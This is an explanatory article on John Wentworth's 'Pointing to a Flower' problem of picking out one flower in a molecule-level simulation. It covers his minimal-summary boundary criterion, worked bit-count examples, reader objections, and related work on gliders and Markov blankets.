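# "Pointing to a Flower": John Wentworth's problem of defining an everyday object inside a physics-level model

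## The task: tracking one flower among simulated molecules

"Pointing to a flower" is the problem of writing a rule, precise enough for a computer, that picks out the same flower a person would, using only a simulation of the molecules in a garden. A sufficiently detailed simulation tracks only molecules, but a person looking at the garden sees a flower, and can find it again a week later, when it has opened, leaned toward the sun and exchanged much of its water. John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people actually want), posed the problem on 18 May 2020 in *Pointing to a Flower*. The post appeared on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two connected discussion sites where much alignment theory is first published.

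The program starts from the simulation, which tracks every molecule at every moment. This is the *low-level model*, a description of the world in its smallest modelled parts. At time zero, a user draws a boundary around one flower, only to show which object they mean. The program gets no other help, and Wentworth told one reader that there is no training data beyond this drawing. For any later time, the program should be able to compute a box that encloses the flower, render a picture of the flower with the background removed, and list the particles inside the flower at that time.

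The list is the hard part, because the box and the picture follow from it. The molecules are numbered from 1 to N, and S(0) is the set of molecules inside the user's boundary. The task is to find a rule that takes S(0) and the whole simulated history as input and returns S(t), the molecules that make up the flower at time t. A one-gram flower, which is mostly water, has roughly 3 × 10²² molecules, far more than any molecular simulation has included. That does not matter here, because Wentworth asked how to write such code "even in principle".

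The rule has to keep identifying the same flower as that flower changes, even if others nearby look just like it. Most of the flower's molecules are regularly replaced. The flower may move, both through space and relative to other flowers, and it may grow, bloom and wilt. If it has died and rotted away, so that no distinguishable flower remains, Wentworth allows the code to return an error.

These requirements all rest on one standard, that the code should capture roughly what a human means by "this flower". A definition fails if somebody can describe a situation in which it gives one answer and a sensible person gives another, and no laboratory measurement could overrule the person. Where sensible people have no answer, the task doesn't require one.

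### Why an alignment researcher would ask

The simulation contains every fact about the flower. Wentworth made this point about trees three months later, in *Alignment By Default*. A molecule-by-molecule model of a forest contains everything there is to know about the trees, just as the physical forest does. It can predict anything a tree will do, but it does not mark which molecules make up a tree. He called the missing specification of where the object sits in the low-level model its "embedding", and he used "pointing to" an object to mean specifying its embedding. Better prediction does not supply the embedding, because a model can predict perfectly by tracking only molecules.

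The problem matters because people care about everyday objects rather than molecules. In a May 2022 interview on the podcast AXRP (episode 15), Wentworth said that he cares about "my pants and windows and trees and stuff" and not so much about quantum field fluctuations. Suppose someone asks an AI system to keep a particular flower alive, and the system models the garden as molecules. The request has no meaning in that model until something connects the word "flower" to some of those molecules and keeps the connection right as the molecules change. The same is true of requests about other people, where more is at stake. Wentworth also expected a solution to help any attempt to learn human values from data, because a learner that knew which objects people could care about would have vastly fewer candidate values to sort through than one that had to consider every conceivable preference over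 quantum fields.

A flower is in this sense an *abstract object*, a thing that is not a basic part of the low-level model but that someone can describe on top of it. Wentworth had been working on abstraction for some months. *What is Abstraction?*, from December 2019, describes it as throwing away information about a detailed model while keeping enough to make reliable predictions about some aspects of it. For example, a gas has an enormous number of particles, but its temperature, volume and number of particles are enough to predict its pressure. A street map leaves out potholes and water mains but still gives the shortest route to the park. In the interview, Wentworth held up a water bottle and noted that about six numbers fix its position, although it contains something like a mole of particles (6 × 10²³). But somebody has to decide which particles count as the bottle before anyone can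 summarise them with six numbers, and the flower problem is about that earlier decision.

The research was also meant to help explain agents. The Long-Term Future Fund (2019), a grant-maker, had given Wentworth $30,000 to build a theory of abstraction for "embedded agency", the study of agents that are themselves part of the world they reason about. A physics-level model has no built-in boundary between such an agent and its surroundings, just as it has none around a flower, so a theory of where one boundary comes from ought to help with the other. LessWrong's *Abstraction* page lists a post by Wentworth on the agent's boundary about three weeks after the flower post. Both belong to a series titled *Abstraction 2020*. *Public Static*, a more polished entry from June 2020, describes most of the series as a log of work in progress. Abstraction is still the main topic of *The Plan*, his yearly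 research update, for 2025.

### Six definitions that fail

Wentworth listed six simple definitions of the flower and gave at least one counterexample to each. He later used the counterexamples as test cases for his own answer.

A first attempt is to define the flower permanently as the molecules inside its boundary at time zero. This takes one line of code, since S(t) always equals S(0). But water rises through the stem and evaporates from the petals, and the rest of the flower's material is also replaced over time. The original molecules soon spread through the air and soil, and the "bounding box" around them covers the whole garden. People who track a flower are therefore not tracking a fixed set of molecules.

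Defining the flower as whatever lies inside its original region also fails. This handles the turnover of molecules, but the flower can move. If someone carries the pot indoors, the code keeps reporting the contents of the original region, which now holds only air.

Defining the flower by its appearance fails, although it seems more promising because people recognise flowers by sight. Under this definition, the flower is whatever looks, in a rendered image, like the thing inside the boundary at time zero. A bud looks quite different from the open flower it becomes, so the code loses the flower as soon as it blooms. A second flower of the same variety may look almost the same, so the code may pick up the wrong one. When a reader suggested that image-recognition networks had nearly solved the problem, Wentworth replied that such networks "don't even have a notion of what 'different flowers'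 means" beyond looking different in an image. A person who sees two flowers that look identical still counts two, and can ask which is the one from yesterday.

Wentworth argues that the program can't rely on learning what flowers are in general, because the garden may hold only one. Clustering, a standard way to learn kinds of things, groups data points by similarity, so it needs a pattern that recurs. People can also recognise and keep track of strange objects that resemble nothing they have seen before. Even in a garden full of flowers, a cluster would only identify the kind *flower*, while the program has to track the individual flower the user drew a boundary around.

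The fifth definition takes the flower to be the region of high density that connects, through space and time, with the region inside the original boundary. It doesn't depend on which molecules are present, so it still works as the flower's molecules are replaced. Requiring continuity through time allows the flower to move and change shape, while excluding a similar flower a metre away. But the definition relies on air being hundreds of times less dense than a petal. If the flower is put in a bucket of water, that contrast disappears and the region spreads to fill the bucket. The definition also has trouble with a flower growing in the ground, because the stem and roots connect it to soil that is at least as dense. People can still tell a flower from the water around it, so they must be using something other than density.

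The last definition uses biology, starting with the consensus sequence of all the DNA inside the original boundary, meaning the typical letter at each position. It then picks out the lipid bilayer membranes (the double layers of fatty molecules that enclose cells) whose contents include DNA roughly identical to that sequence. The flower is the contents of those membranes plus anything within a few microns of them. The counterexample is expansion microscopy, a laboratory technique that enlarges a biological specimen so that a microscope can resolve its fine structure. In Wentworth's version, the cells burst as the flower swells, so the membranes no longer enclose anything, but he held that it is still the same flower.

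This is the least secure of his counterexamples, because the expanded flower is dead and some people would rather call it a preparation made from the flower. But the definition has other problems. It fails for clonal organisms, whose individuals share the same DNA, and it would struggle to separate two roses on one bush for the same reason. It also doesn't apply to a chair or a teacup. People seem to track those the same way they track flowers, which suggests that the right definition should not mention biology at all. Adding more facts about flowers would presumably fail too, because each fact describes something flowers usually have, and an inventive reader can think of a way to remove it while leaving the flower.

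### Bits, mutual information and latent variables

Wentworth's own proposal measures boundaries by the amount of information that they require, and it needs a few ideas from probability and information theory.

A *random variable* is a quantity whose value is uncertain, together with a probability for each value it might take. For example, let V be the pattern of veins in a petal, and suppose there are eight possible patterns, all equally likely. The position of each molecule at each moment in the simulated garden can also be a random variable, for an observer who does not know exactly where every molecule is.

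Information theory measures uncertainty in *bits*. One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin flip, or in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. It takes three such questions to find one pattern among eight, since each answer halves the list, so V carries three bits of uncertainty. The general formula, which also covers unequal probabilities, is

H(V) = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v),

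where the sum runs over the possible values v. With eight values of probability 1/8 each, it gives 8 × (1/8) × 3 = 3. H(V) is the *entropy* of V.

*Mutual information* is how much the uncertainty about one variable drops, on average, when someone learns another:

I(V; W) = H(V) − H(V | W),

where H(V | W) is the uncertainty about V that remains once W is known. Suppose W is a careful drawing of the same petal from yesterday, and the veins have not changed. The drawing removes all the uncertainty, so the mutual information is three bits. Now let W be a photograph from the far side of the garden, sharp enough to show whether the veins are coarse or fine but nothing more. If four of the patterns are coarse and four are fine, the photograph leaves four candidates, or two bits of uncertainty, and the mutual information is one bit. Noise reduces it further. If haze makes the photograph show the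 wrong type 11% of the time, only about half a bit gets through. The veins of an unrelated flower give no information about V, and there the mutual information is zero.

A *latent variable* is a quantity in a model that someone infers but never observes directly. When a gardener sees drooping leaves and concludes that the soil around the roots is dry, the dryness is a latent variable in the gardener's model of the garden. Much of what people care about is also latent, including other people's happiness. Wentworth later used the name "pointers problem" for the question of what such variables correspond to in the world.

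In the vein example, yesterday's petal and today's petal share all three bits about the veins, while an observer across the garden gets at most one. Wentworth's answer to the flower problem depends on this contrast.

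## The proposed answer: the boundary that needs the smallest summary

Wentworth's answer builds on another of his 2020 posts, *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, which defines abstracting a thing as keeping only the information about it that matters far away. An astronomer predicting the path of the sun can treat other stars as points, because at such distances only each star's total mass and the position of its centre of mass matter. Someone who types 4+3 into a computer can ignore the exact voltages in the chip, because they affect components within a few microns but only the number 7 reaches the screen.

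### Information at a distance

The definition sorts the variables of the low-level model into three sets. X contains the variables that someone wants to summarise, such as the positions of a flower's molecules. Y contains variables far away from X, such as the state of a retina across the garden. Z contains the noisy variables in between, here the air, through which X and Y interact. Noise in Z wipes out most of the detail in X, so only some summary f(X) matters to Y. *Public Static* gives the condition as

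P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X)).

The formula means that knowing f(X) lets you predict Y as well as knowing all of X would. Z doesn't appear in the formula because Wentworth averages over it, so you don't have to know where each air molecule is. Many summaries meet the condition, including the useless one that keeps all of X. The smallest one gives two states of X the same label whenever they lead to the same probabilities for everything far away.

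"Noisy" is a loose word here. A reader of *Public Static* objected that a brick wall hides what is behind it because it is opaque, so calling it noisy seems odd. The reader also recognized that the formula holds either way.

Wentworth later gave a more general reason to expect detail to disappear in *The Telephone Theorem* (2021), named after the game in which a whispered message passes down a line of people. If the flower is surrounded by nested shells of air, information about it has to cross each shell to reach the next. The mutual information between the flower and each successive shell can't rise, and it can't drop below zero, so it must level off. After that, each shell passes on the remaining information almost perfectly, while any information that keeps degrading from shell to shell eventually disappears.

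The theorem doesn't show that the summaries are small. One reader called its mathematics "pretty tautological" and had no idea how to find the surviving quantities in a general system. The small size of the summaries is an empirical observation about our world, and Wentworth presents it that way in *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, a set of talk slides, where he writes that people can pick chunks of the world whose summaries have few dimensions.

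### From a summary to a boundary

So far X has been given, but in the flower problem X is the unknown. Wentworth therefore compares choices of X by how much information f(X) must contain for each one.

For Wentworth, a boundary is a choice of low-level variables at every moment, so it extends through time as well as space. The user's drawing fixes the boundary only at time zero. If somebody later moves the pot, one possible boundary follows the flower and another stays where the flower used to be.

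For both boundaries, f(X) has to include some facts about the original flower, such as the shape of its surface, which affects air currents, the paths of insects and raindrops, and the image on the retina of anyone looking at it. f(X) has to include the relative positions of the flower's cells only if the boundary stays behind. In that case, the flower itself later counts as something far away, and because its cells keep roughly the same arrangement, their positions at time zero predict a great deal about Y. If the boundary follows the flower, those positions are mostly invisible from far away, so f(X) can leave them out.

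Wentworth concludes that the true flower is the boundary that locally minimizes the information in f(X), given the user's drawing. Any small change to that boundary makes the required summary larger. The minimum is local rather than global because a garden contains many objects, and each should have its own minimum.

Wentworth doesn't say exactly which quantity to minimise. Two candidates are the entropy of f(X) and the mutual information between X and Y, and they can differ enormously. For example, if the haze is so thick that the photograph from across the garden is right about whether a petal's veins are coarse or fine only 50.1% of the time, the mutual information is about three millionths of a bit. But f(X) still has to use a full bit to record the vein type, because coarse and fine veins give slightly different probabilities for the photograph. Real noise seldom reduces a signal to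 exactly zero, so an exact summary would have to include nearly everything that leaks out, however faintly. Mutual information, or an f(X) that only has to predict Y approximately, fits his argument better.

### A flower with 1,003 bits

A numerical example, which is not Wentworth's, illustrates the argument. A flower has 1,000 hidden bits, which describe the arrangement of its cells, and three visible bits, which describe its shape. An independent fair coin flip sets each bit, which then stays fixed. The flower is at place A at time 0 and at place B, across the garden, at time 1. An observer far from both places ends up with a perfect three-bit record of the shape and learns nothing about the cells. Everything else is air that carries no information. Because the record has no noise, entropy and mutual information give the same totals.

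Suppose the boundary follows the flower, so that X is the contents of A at time 0 and of B at time 1. The observer's record is the only far-away variable connected to X, and f(X) needs 3 bits.

If the boundary stays at A, then X is the flower at time 0 and a patch of air at time 1. The flower at B now belongs to Y and shares all its bits with the flower that stood at A, so the summary has to contain 1,003 bits. A boundary that stops after time 0 also needs a 1,003-bit summary, for the same reason.

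The result depends on B being far from A. If the flower moves only a little, its new position may still fall among the in-between variables, which the calculation averages over. In that case, the boundary that stays at A also needs a 3-bit summary. The criterion therefore can't locate the edge of a flower more finely than the width of the zone between "inside" and "far away". Wentworth says physical distance should mostly decide what counts as far.

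### The rejected definitions as test cases

Wentworth marked each counterexample to the six simple definitions "not a problem" for his own definition. His support for these verdicts varies. His argument for the definition directly addresses the moving flower. The solitary flower needs no argument, since the definition uses no data from other flowers.

For the lookalike, Wentworth says only that the criterion relies on internal structure, but a calculation supports him. Suppose the example includes a second flower with the same three visible bits and 1,000 hidden bits of its own. A boundary that starts on the first flower and switches to the second leaves part of each flower's history outside, so it needs a summary of 2,003 bits, compared with 3 for a boundary that stays with the first flower.

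Wentworth dismisses molecular turnover in one sentence, saying that the relevant information doesn't travel with individual molecules. This is right as long as new molecules replace the old ones and the arrangement survives. A water molecule that has evaporated from a petal carries almost no information about where in the petal it was. A boundary around the departed molecules would leave the flower outside and need about as large a summary as a boundary that stays at A.

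Wentworth argues that expansion microscopy would be useless if swelling the specimen scrambled its fine structure. This is good evidence that the information survives, but it doesn't show that the swollen specimen is still the same flower unless one already accepts that surviving structure makes it the same.

The other two verdicts are closer to assertions. Wentworth states that mutual information "still follows the same pattern" when a flower blooms or wilts. This is plausible for an opening bud, because plant cells stay attached to their neighbours and don't migrate. As a flower rots, its hidden bits disappear and ending the boundary there adds less and less to the summary, so no single moment marks the end of the flower, which is roughly how people see it. He says that for the flower in a bucket, water should wipe out fine detail at least as well as air does. That is probably true of cell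 positions, but he gives no estimate.

### Perfect knowledge

Wentworth then raised several difficulties himself. One is that mutual information requires uncertainty, which a deterministic world may not contain. If someone knows the state of every molecule and the laws are deterministic, every variable has zero entropy. In the example, the boundary that follows the flower and the boundary that stays at A would both need a summary of 0 bits, so the size of the summary would no longer distinguish them.

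The flower task has this problem because the program can read every molecule's position from the simulation. A single run gives each hidden bit one value. To calculate mutual information, the program also needs probabilities for other ways the garden could have been, and somebody has to supply them.

Wentworth suggests three possible sources of the uncertainty: physics may be fundamentally random, the initial conditions may be random, or an observer inside the world may not know all the details. Filan (2022), in *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, asked him how anyone could be uncertain in a deterministic world. Wentworth replied that a person has far too few atoms to encode the states of all the other atoms in the universe. Many different worlds therefore look the same to that person.

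In the flower post, he called the uncertain observer the "obvious" answer but was not fully satisfied with it, because a superintelligence with very precise knowledge of every molecule should still be able to use the concept of a flower. He turned to causality to solve this, requiring f(X) to contain whatever is needed to predict far-away variables under *interventions*, meaning changes somebody makes from outside the normal course of events.

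If someone rearranges the flower's cells at time 0, the contents of B at time 1 change accordingly. For the boundary that stays at A, f(X) must distinguish all 2¹⁰⁰³ possible settings of the flower, which takes 1,003 bits. For the boundary that follows the flower, only changes of shape have effects far away. There are eight shapes, so f(X) needs 3 bits. This restores the original difference between the two boundaries without using probabilities.

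It is less clear that this works for real molecules. Small disturbances grow in a chaotic system, so moving one cell would eventually alter the exact paths of air molecules all over the garden. Every hidden bit would then matter far away to a mind able to calculate those paths. Wentworth responds that chaos makes low-level interventions look basically like noise "for our purposes", and he admits that this is "very hand-wavy". This response seems to work only if the far-away variables are coarse, such as the image on a retina, and not exact molecular positions. But choosing coarse variables is already a kind of abstraction, and the criterion was supposed to explain where abstractions come from.

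The choice of interventions matters too. In *Public Static*, Wentworth notes that we don't expect fluid dynamics to hold if somebody pushes all the molecules in a small region into one corner. He suggests a weaker test, in which the intervention samples from the molecular states compatible with some high-level change.

### Microwaves and other leaks

Radiation, as well as air, can carry information from a flower to its surroundings. Physicists could probably map a flower's interior from three metres away, using microwaves or something similar. If such radiation carries the hidden bits outward all the time, then even the boundary that follows the flower needs a 1,003-bit summary, and it loses its advantage.

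Wentworth has two replies. First, a boundary divides up the variables of the model and need not be a surface in space, so the modeller can count the microwaves as "nearby" wherever they are. Once they hit ordinary matter, noise should quickly destroy the detail they carry, unless someone has set up an instrument to detect them. Second, people want a model of the whole world, with many objects in it, and the far-away variables are the ones inside those other objects. Microwaves then matter only if they carry detail from one object to another.

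The exception for instruments is serious. Suppose a laboratory scans the flower and stores its 1,000 hidden bits on a disk. Every boundary that leaves the disk among the far-away variables now needs a summary of 1,003 bits, whereas a boundary around both the flower and the disk needs only 3. Yet nobody would call the disk part of the flower. The modeller can avoid this result by declaring the disk "nearby", but then a person is deciding what the criterion was meant to determine. Counting only variables inside other objects doesn't help, since a disk is an object. It also means that the program can't find the flower alone, but has to find all the objects together, because it needs the other objects' boundaries to know what is far away.

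Engineers face leaks like this in practice. A reader of *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* brought up row hammer, a fault in memory chips in which repeated access to one row of cells can flip bits in the rows beside it. Programmers can normally ignore the electric charges in a chip, but row hammer is an exception. Filan raised a related puzzle about a house that beams a television show in one direction and its occupants' heart rates in another. Wentworth accepted that the abstraction depends on which direction one moves away from the house. In a later version of the theory, he looks instead for regions that share information, such as the cone of air that carries the show.

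### Boundaries that include too much

A strange enough boundary can need a smaller summary than the sensible one. Wentworth imagines a boundary that follows every particle that has interacted with the flower. If the boundary in the example encloses the flower, the light that leaves it and the observer's record, nothing outside has any connection with X, and the summary shrinks from 3 bits to 0.

His remedy is to add the complexity of the boundary to the information in f(X). He doesn't say how to measure complexity or how heavily to weigh it. Suppose that describing the flower's move to B takes 20 bits, and that describing the light and the record takes another 40. With a weight w on complexity, the totals are

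- 1,003 for the boundary that stays at A,
- 3 + 20w for the boundary that follows the flower,
- 60w for the boundary that also takes in the light and the record.

The boundary that follows the flower has the lowest total for any w between 0.075 and 50. That range is wide, but it comes from invented numbers. A real flower sways, grows and opens, so an exact description of its outline would be very long.

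With the penalty, the criterion would also tend to choose a rounded shape with some air in it. A smooth outline is simpler than one that follows every fold of every petal, and the extra air adds almost nothing to f(X) because it carries so little information. That shape would be good enough for a bounding box, but not for a list of the particles inside the flower.

The penalty may be less necessary in a real garden than in the example. The observer in the example is a three-bit record, but a person has an enormous amount of hidden structure that persists over time. The user's drawing leaves the person outside the boundary at time zero. If the boundary included the person later, it would cut across that structure, and the summary would grow by far more than three bits.

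### Structure that nobody has seen

People keep track of flowers without knowing how the cells inside are arranged. Wentworth's definition depends on that hidden structure, but he says people don't need to know its details to use the definition. They need only a model in which the flower has some internal structure that closely resembles what it was the day before. For example, he has never studied the veins of a flower outside his apartment, but he expects them to branch in roughly the same way from one day to the next.

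The calculation supports him, since the totals of 3 and 1,003 follow from the probabilities alone, without knowledge of any hidden bit's value. The criterion is easier to apply without complete knowledge, which reduced both totals to zero.

Wentworth also argues that this ignorance helps to explain why human concepts have the form they do. Since Y depends on X only through f(X), the summary contains everything anyone could learn about the flower from far away. It consists of what a person can find out without cutting the flower open or using a microscope, which is all that most people know about their flowers. This supports f(X) as an account of what people know about a flower, but it is weaker support for the boundary, because a person watching a pot move across a garden follows its visible shape and never compares hidden structure. The criterion is best read as a definition of what the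 person is tracking that leaves open how they track it.

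## Objections from readers, and the test that was proposed

### Clustering and image recognition

A commenter on *Pointing to a Flower* thought that people recognise objects by something close to clustering, the method Wentworth had rejected because a garden may hold only one flower. The commenter suggested that the brain can handle new objects by combining patterns it already knows, so someone familiar with rubber and with wine glasses would recognise a rubber wine glass at first sight. The commenter found no particular fault in Wentworth's argument but doubted that a method so different from clustering could reliably match human judgement. In the commenter's view, either the method would often give answers that people find strange, or Wentworth had built human intuition into it without noticing.

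Wentworth replied that the two methods are related. People infer a flower's lasting internal structure by assuming hidden variables that would explain the patterns they observe, which is roughly what Bayesian clustering does. His criterion identifies the hidden structure directly, without an observer, so it should pick out the things that such clustering could in principle discover.

This explains why the answers might agree, but only for things with lasting physical structure. The commenter gave "emotion", "grammar", "running" and "cold" as examples of concepts that come from recurring patterns without such structure, and Wentworth accepted the point. The rubber wine glass doesn't settle the flower problem either, because recognising a kind of thing differs from tracking one individual.

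The commenter who favoured image recognition had a better answer to Wentworth's point about lookalike flowers. Companies already sell face-identification systems that are reliable enough for payments and work on faces they were never trained on, the commenter noted. They also sell movement trackers that use history and continuity to avoid mixing up twins. The exchange ended there. Wentworth was right about networks that classify single images, but a tracker that uses continuity could presumably follow a flower across a garden on video.

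A tracker trained on camera images would still not do what Wentworth asked, because it can't list the particles inside the flower. He also wanted a definition that still works if the underlying physics changes. He said his own would hold "just fine" if the simulator switched from classical to quantum mechanics, and challenged the commenter to try that with an image network.

### Petals, missing cells and cubic metres of air

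Several comments concern which things count as objects. One commenter pointed out that a flower petal is also an object and asked how the program could know that the user didn't mean a petal. Wentworth agreed that a boundary around a petal should also be a local minimum. The program can tell which object the user meant because the user's drawing encloses the whole flower at time zero. The commenter then proposed "the flower except for cell #13749788206", which nobody would normally call an object. Wentworth accepted this one too, saying that it is an odd thing to think about but that a person can keep track of it once somebody has pointed it out.

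The earlier example, a flower with three visible bits and 1,000 hidden ones, supports him. Suppose one cell accounts for 10 of the hidden bits, independently of the rest. If the boundary leaves that cell out at every time, nothing inside the boundary is connected with those 10 bits, and the summary still needs only 3 bits. If the boundary includes the cell at time 0 and leaves it out at time 1, the cell outside shares its 10 bits with the earlier cell inside, and the summary needs 13. Whoever draws the boundary therefore decides whether the cell belongs to the flower, and the criterion favours keeping that choice the same over time.

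The figure of 13 depends on counting the missing cell as far away. A cell still in its petal would normally be one of the in-between variables, and dropping it at time 1 would then carry no penalty.

Wentworth hoped that a rough outline of the flower would be good enough, because the program could refine it by moving to the closest local minimum. But if the flower without one cell is already a local minimum, the program will not correct an outline that misses that cell. His penalty on complicated boundaries might help, since an outline with a cell-sized hole takes longer to describe.

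Other examples test whether the criterion excludes things that people can point to but that Wentworth says are not natural objects. One is "this cubic meter of air". Wentworth asked where it would be five minutes later. It could be the same region of space, the same molecules, or a region that has drifted with the wind, and people have no natural answer. The criterion gives no answer either, because air keeps almost no structure for a boundary to follow.

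Wentworth put the north half of a flower in the same class, but the example contradicts him. If the user draws a line around the cells on the north side, which hold 500 of the hidden bits, a boundary that follows those cells needs a summary of at most 3 bits, and one that loses some of them along the way needs more. Half a flower therefore passes for the same reason as a flower missing one cell. In a real flower, veins cross the cut and the two halves have related shapes, which might be enough to rule the half out, but Wentworth didn't make that argument. He observed instead that no culture has a word for the north half of a flower. This suggests that something limits which objects people recognise, but it doesn't show that the limit comes from the size of a summary.

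The seat of a chair moulded from one piece of plastic is a harder case, because people have a word for it. Wentworth answered that the chair is the natural object and people locate the seat relative to it, though he said he had not yet fully thought this out. If the chair changed shape drastically, there might be no good answer to which part was the seat. The same approach would work for the flower's north half, if the phrase means whichever side faces north at the time. These cases suggest that the criterion works better for finding where a thing has gone than for deciding which things are objects.

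### Ships, bacteria and observers

Another commenter denied that the problem has an objectively correct answer, because the right way to track a flower depends on why someone is tracking it. People already disagree about whether a flower sent across the galaxy by a *Star Trek* teleporter is the original or an identical copy, and about whether the Ship of Theseus is still the same ship after its crew has replaced every plank, one at a time. The commenter wanted a program that would recognise such cases and answer "N/A".

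Wentworth replied that a question without a single correct answer can still have a correct method, which would return several answers when a case is ambiguous. He thought his own method did this in mostly the same cases that people find hard. Another commenter raised a second ship, built from the discarded planks, and a bacterium that divides in two. Wentworth said that these have several locally minimal boundaries, and that the choice between them depends on which variables count as far away. The second ship inherits the internal structure of the wood, but its nails may be in new places and its boards in a new order. Such differences matter only if the modeller is interested in something they affect.

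The numerical example supports him less here. If a machine makes an exact copy of the flower, the two flowers at time 1 share the same 1,003 bits. A boundary that follows only one of them needs a summary of 1,003 bits. Extending it to include one 10-bit cell of the other flower lowers the figure to 993, and each further cell lowers it again, down to 3 bits for a boundary around both. Following one copy is therefore not a local minimum, and the criterion selects the pair, which few people would call "the flower". A dividing bacterium is a milder case, since the daughters share nearly all their DNA. The modeller can recover Wentworth's separate answers by declaring one copy "nearby", but then the modeller's purpose decides the answer, as the first commenter said it must.

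A teleporter that destroys the original causes no ambiguity under Wentworth's criterion. Wentworth said that if someone rebuilt the ship perfectly, down to the molecules, his method would unambiguously count it as the same ship. Many people find that case hard, so the cases people find hard only partly overlap with those that are hard under the criterion.

Wentworth had already said that the choice of far-away things is the subjective part of his account. In *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent* (Soto, 2024), a published conversation between the two, Martín Soto asked him whether abstractions also depend on goals. Soto suggested that the pressure of a gas is useful only to creatures that care about large-scale patterns, and not to one that cares about the exact position of a single particle. Wentworth answered that wanting to know the position makes no difference. A gas is chaotic,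 so without extremely precise measurements nobody can predict where the particle will be much later any better than pressure, volume and temperature allow.

On this view, what observers can measure matters more than what they want. Soto concluded that observers with different senses might have different natural abstractions. Wentworth agreed, but expected the differences to shrink in practice because a generally intelligent observer can build instruments and learn new abstractions when it needs them. An observer's senses would affect the choice of boundary around the flower as well as the summary. For a creature that could see by microwaves, a boundary that moves with the flower would have no advantage over one that stays in place.

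### A wave as a stand-in for the flower

Wentworth knew that nobody was likely to simulate a flower molecule by molecule soon, so he ended the post by proposing a more practical test, in which the program would track a wave. As a wave moves through its medium, the particles that make it up change. It can also change shape when it meets an obstacle or loses energy, and the simulation can include similar waves or none. A wave therefore has most of the features that made the six simple definitions fail, but simulating it would take a small fraction of the computation.

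The commenter who raised the petal thought a wave would be a good test in many ways but too clean, since it wouldn't reveal problems such as a petal being an object in its own right. A wave may also be too simple, because the criterion depends on structure that stays with the object and is invisible from a distance. Suppose a smooth wave has three bits of visible shape and no hidden bits. If a distant observer records the shape, a boundary that follows the wave and one that stays behind both need a 3-bit summary. A fair test would need a wave that carries a lot of fine detail, in a medium noisy enough to keep that detail from spreading.

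Nobody appears to have published a run of the wave test. Wentworth described the obstacles to experiments of this kind in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, a 2021 update on a later project. To find out what information reaches distant variables, a program has to average over all the noise in between, and doing this by brute force takes time that grows extremely fast with the size of the system. Storing the answer is also a problem, because a table of how the patches of wood in one part of a chair depend on those in another needs a number of entries exponential in the number of patches.

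He had working code for linear systems, in which effects are proportional to their causes, and hoped to extend it by treating more complicated systems as approximately linear over small regions. The plan failed because whether a system is chaotic depends on paths that leave a small region and later return to it, so studying the region alone cannot show which information chaos will destroy. But small ripples in many media are nearly linear, so his existing code may have been able to handle a simple version of the wave test.

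### A glider on fixed cells

Thane Ruthenis, who is trying to work out how a program could turn low-level data into a compact model of the world, found a related difficulty in a much simpler system, Conway's Game of Life (*Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 2*, 2025). The game is a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its current state and those of its eight neighbours. A *glider* is a pattern of five live cells that reappears every four steps, one cell further right and one further down.

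The variables in this world are the cells, which don't move. The glider moves across them, so no fixed set of cells is the glider. Ruthenis tried treating the glider as a property of the whole grid, but this quickly became clumsy. The same problem arises with a dog, whose biological cells change in number, and more drastically with a human mind that someone transfers from neurons to a computer.

Wentworth's boundaries in space and time avoid part of this problem. If each cell at each moment is a separate variable, the glider's path is a set of variables that includes the cells it occupies at step 0 and the cells one place down and to the right at step 4. The same approach allows the flower to move. But it works only if the path is the same in every case that the probabilities cover.

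Suppose a coin flip decides whether someone carries the example flower to B or to a third place, C. A boundary fixed in advance on A and then B ends up around the flower half the time, when 3 bits are enough, and misses it the other half, when 1,003 are needed. The average is 503 bits, and one more is needed because the variables on both sides of the boundary reveal how the coin fell. A boundary that followed the flower would need far fewer bits, but it would be a different set of variables after heads than after tails, which Wentworth's definition doesn't cover. Ruthenis makes the general point that methods for learning a structure usually assume many samples of one fixed structure, whereas here the structure changes from sample to sample.

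One repair is to take the path from the single history that the program has, and let only the object's internal details vary. The program still has to find the path, and a three-by-three window that can stay put or move one cell in any direction at each step has about 3 × 10⁹⁵ possible paths over 100 steps. Starting from the user's drawing and extending the path one step at a time, while keeping the summary small, would take much less computation. Wentworth asks only for a local minimum, which seems to allow this. The method might work for a flower or a glider, which move continuously, but it would be little help with the transferred mind.

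A commenter on Ruthenis's post suggested starting with the cells that change. In an otherwise empty world with one glider, these cells form a trail across the grid, and recording when each one changed would also give the glider's path through time. In a crowded world the trails would cross, and the commenter only hoped that other natural steps could separate them. *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014) reports experiments in which measures of information flow identified gliders as the main carriers of information across systems of this type. Such measures pick out gliders as a class by what they do, but following one particular glider through a collision is a further problem.

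*Finding gliders in the game of life*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), avoids drawing a boundary. It imagines scientists who see only two sensors, 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Sensor B fires 100 steps after sensor A on 0.01% of steps, a hundred times more often than chance. The scientists train a model to predict the readings, then look for the reason the model reproduces this pattern, which is that five cells sometimes form a glider and nothing blocks it. In a new case, a program can check whether both things happened. The original explanation may not apply to gliders that arise in unusual ways, such as from a pattern that keeps emitting them. ARC hoped to solve this problem by looking for the latest common cause of both readings, but was unsure that this would work.

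### Algorithms that let the labels move

Jeff Beck and Maxwell Ramstead's *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) addressed moving objects independently of Wentworth and applied its method to simulated data. A *Markov blanket* is a set of variables that, once known, makes what is inside it independent of what is outside. The algorithm labels every small element of a system, at every moment, as part of an object, its blanket or the environment. The labels can change over time, but an element can't pass from object to environment without first being in the blanket. A system has an enormous number of possible blankets, so the algorithm favours those that give the simplest model of the whole system. It doesn't need a user's drawing or a path given in advance.

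Their burning fuse is close to the wave test, because a flame is a travelling wave whose material is constantly replaced by new fuel. They trained the algorithm on 200 simulated flames, recording temperature, fuel and oxidiser at 200 places along the fuse and 800 moments in time. In the highest-scoring solution, the object label followed the flame, the blanket covered the front and back of the burning zone, and the label disappeared when the flame went out. Some runs gave less sensible results, such as labelling the burnt part of the fuse as the object, but these scored lower. Each fuse carried a single flame, so the experiment didn't test whether the algorithm could tell two similar flames apart.

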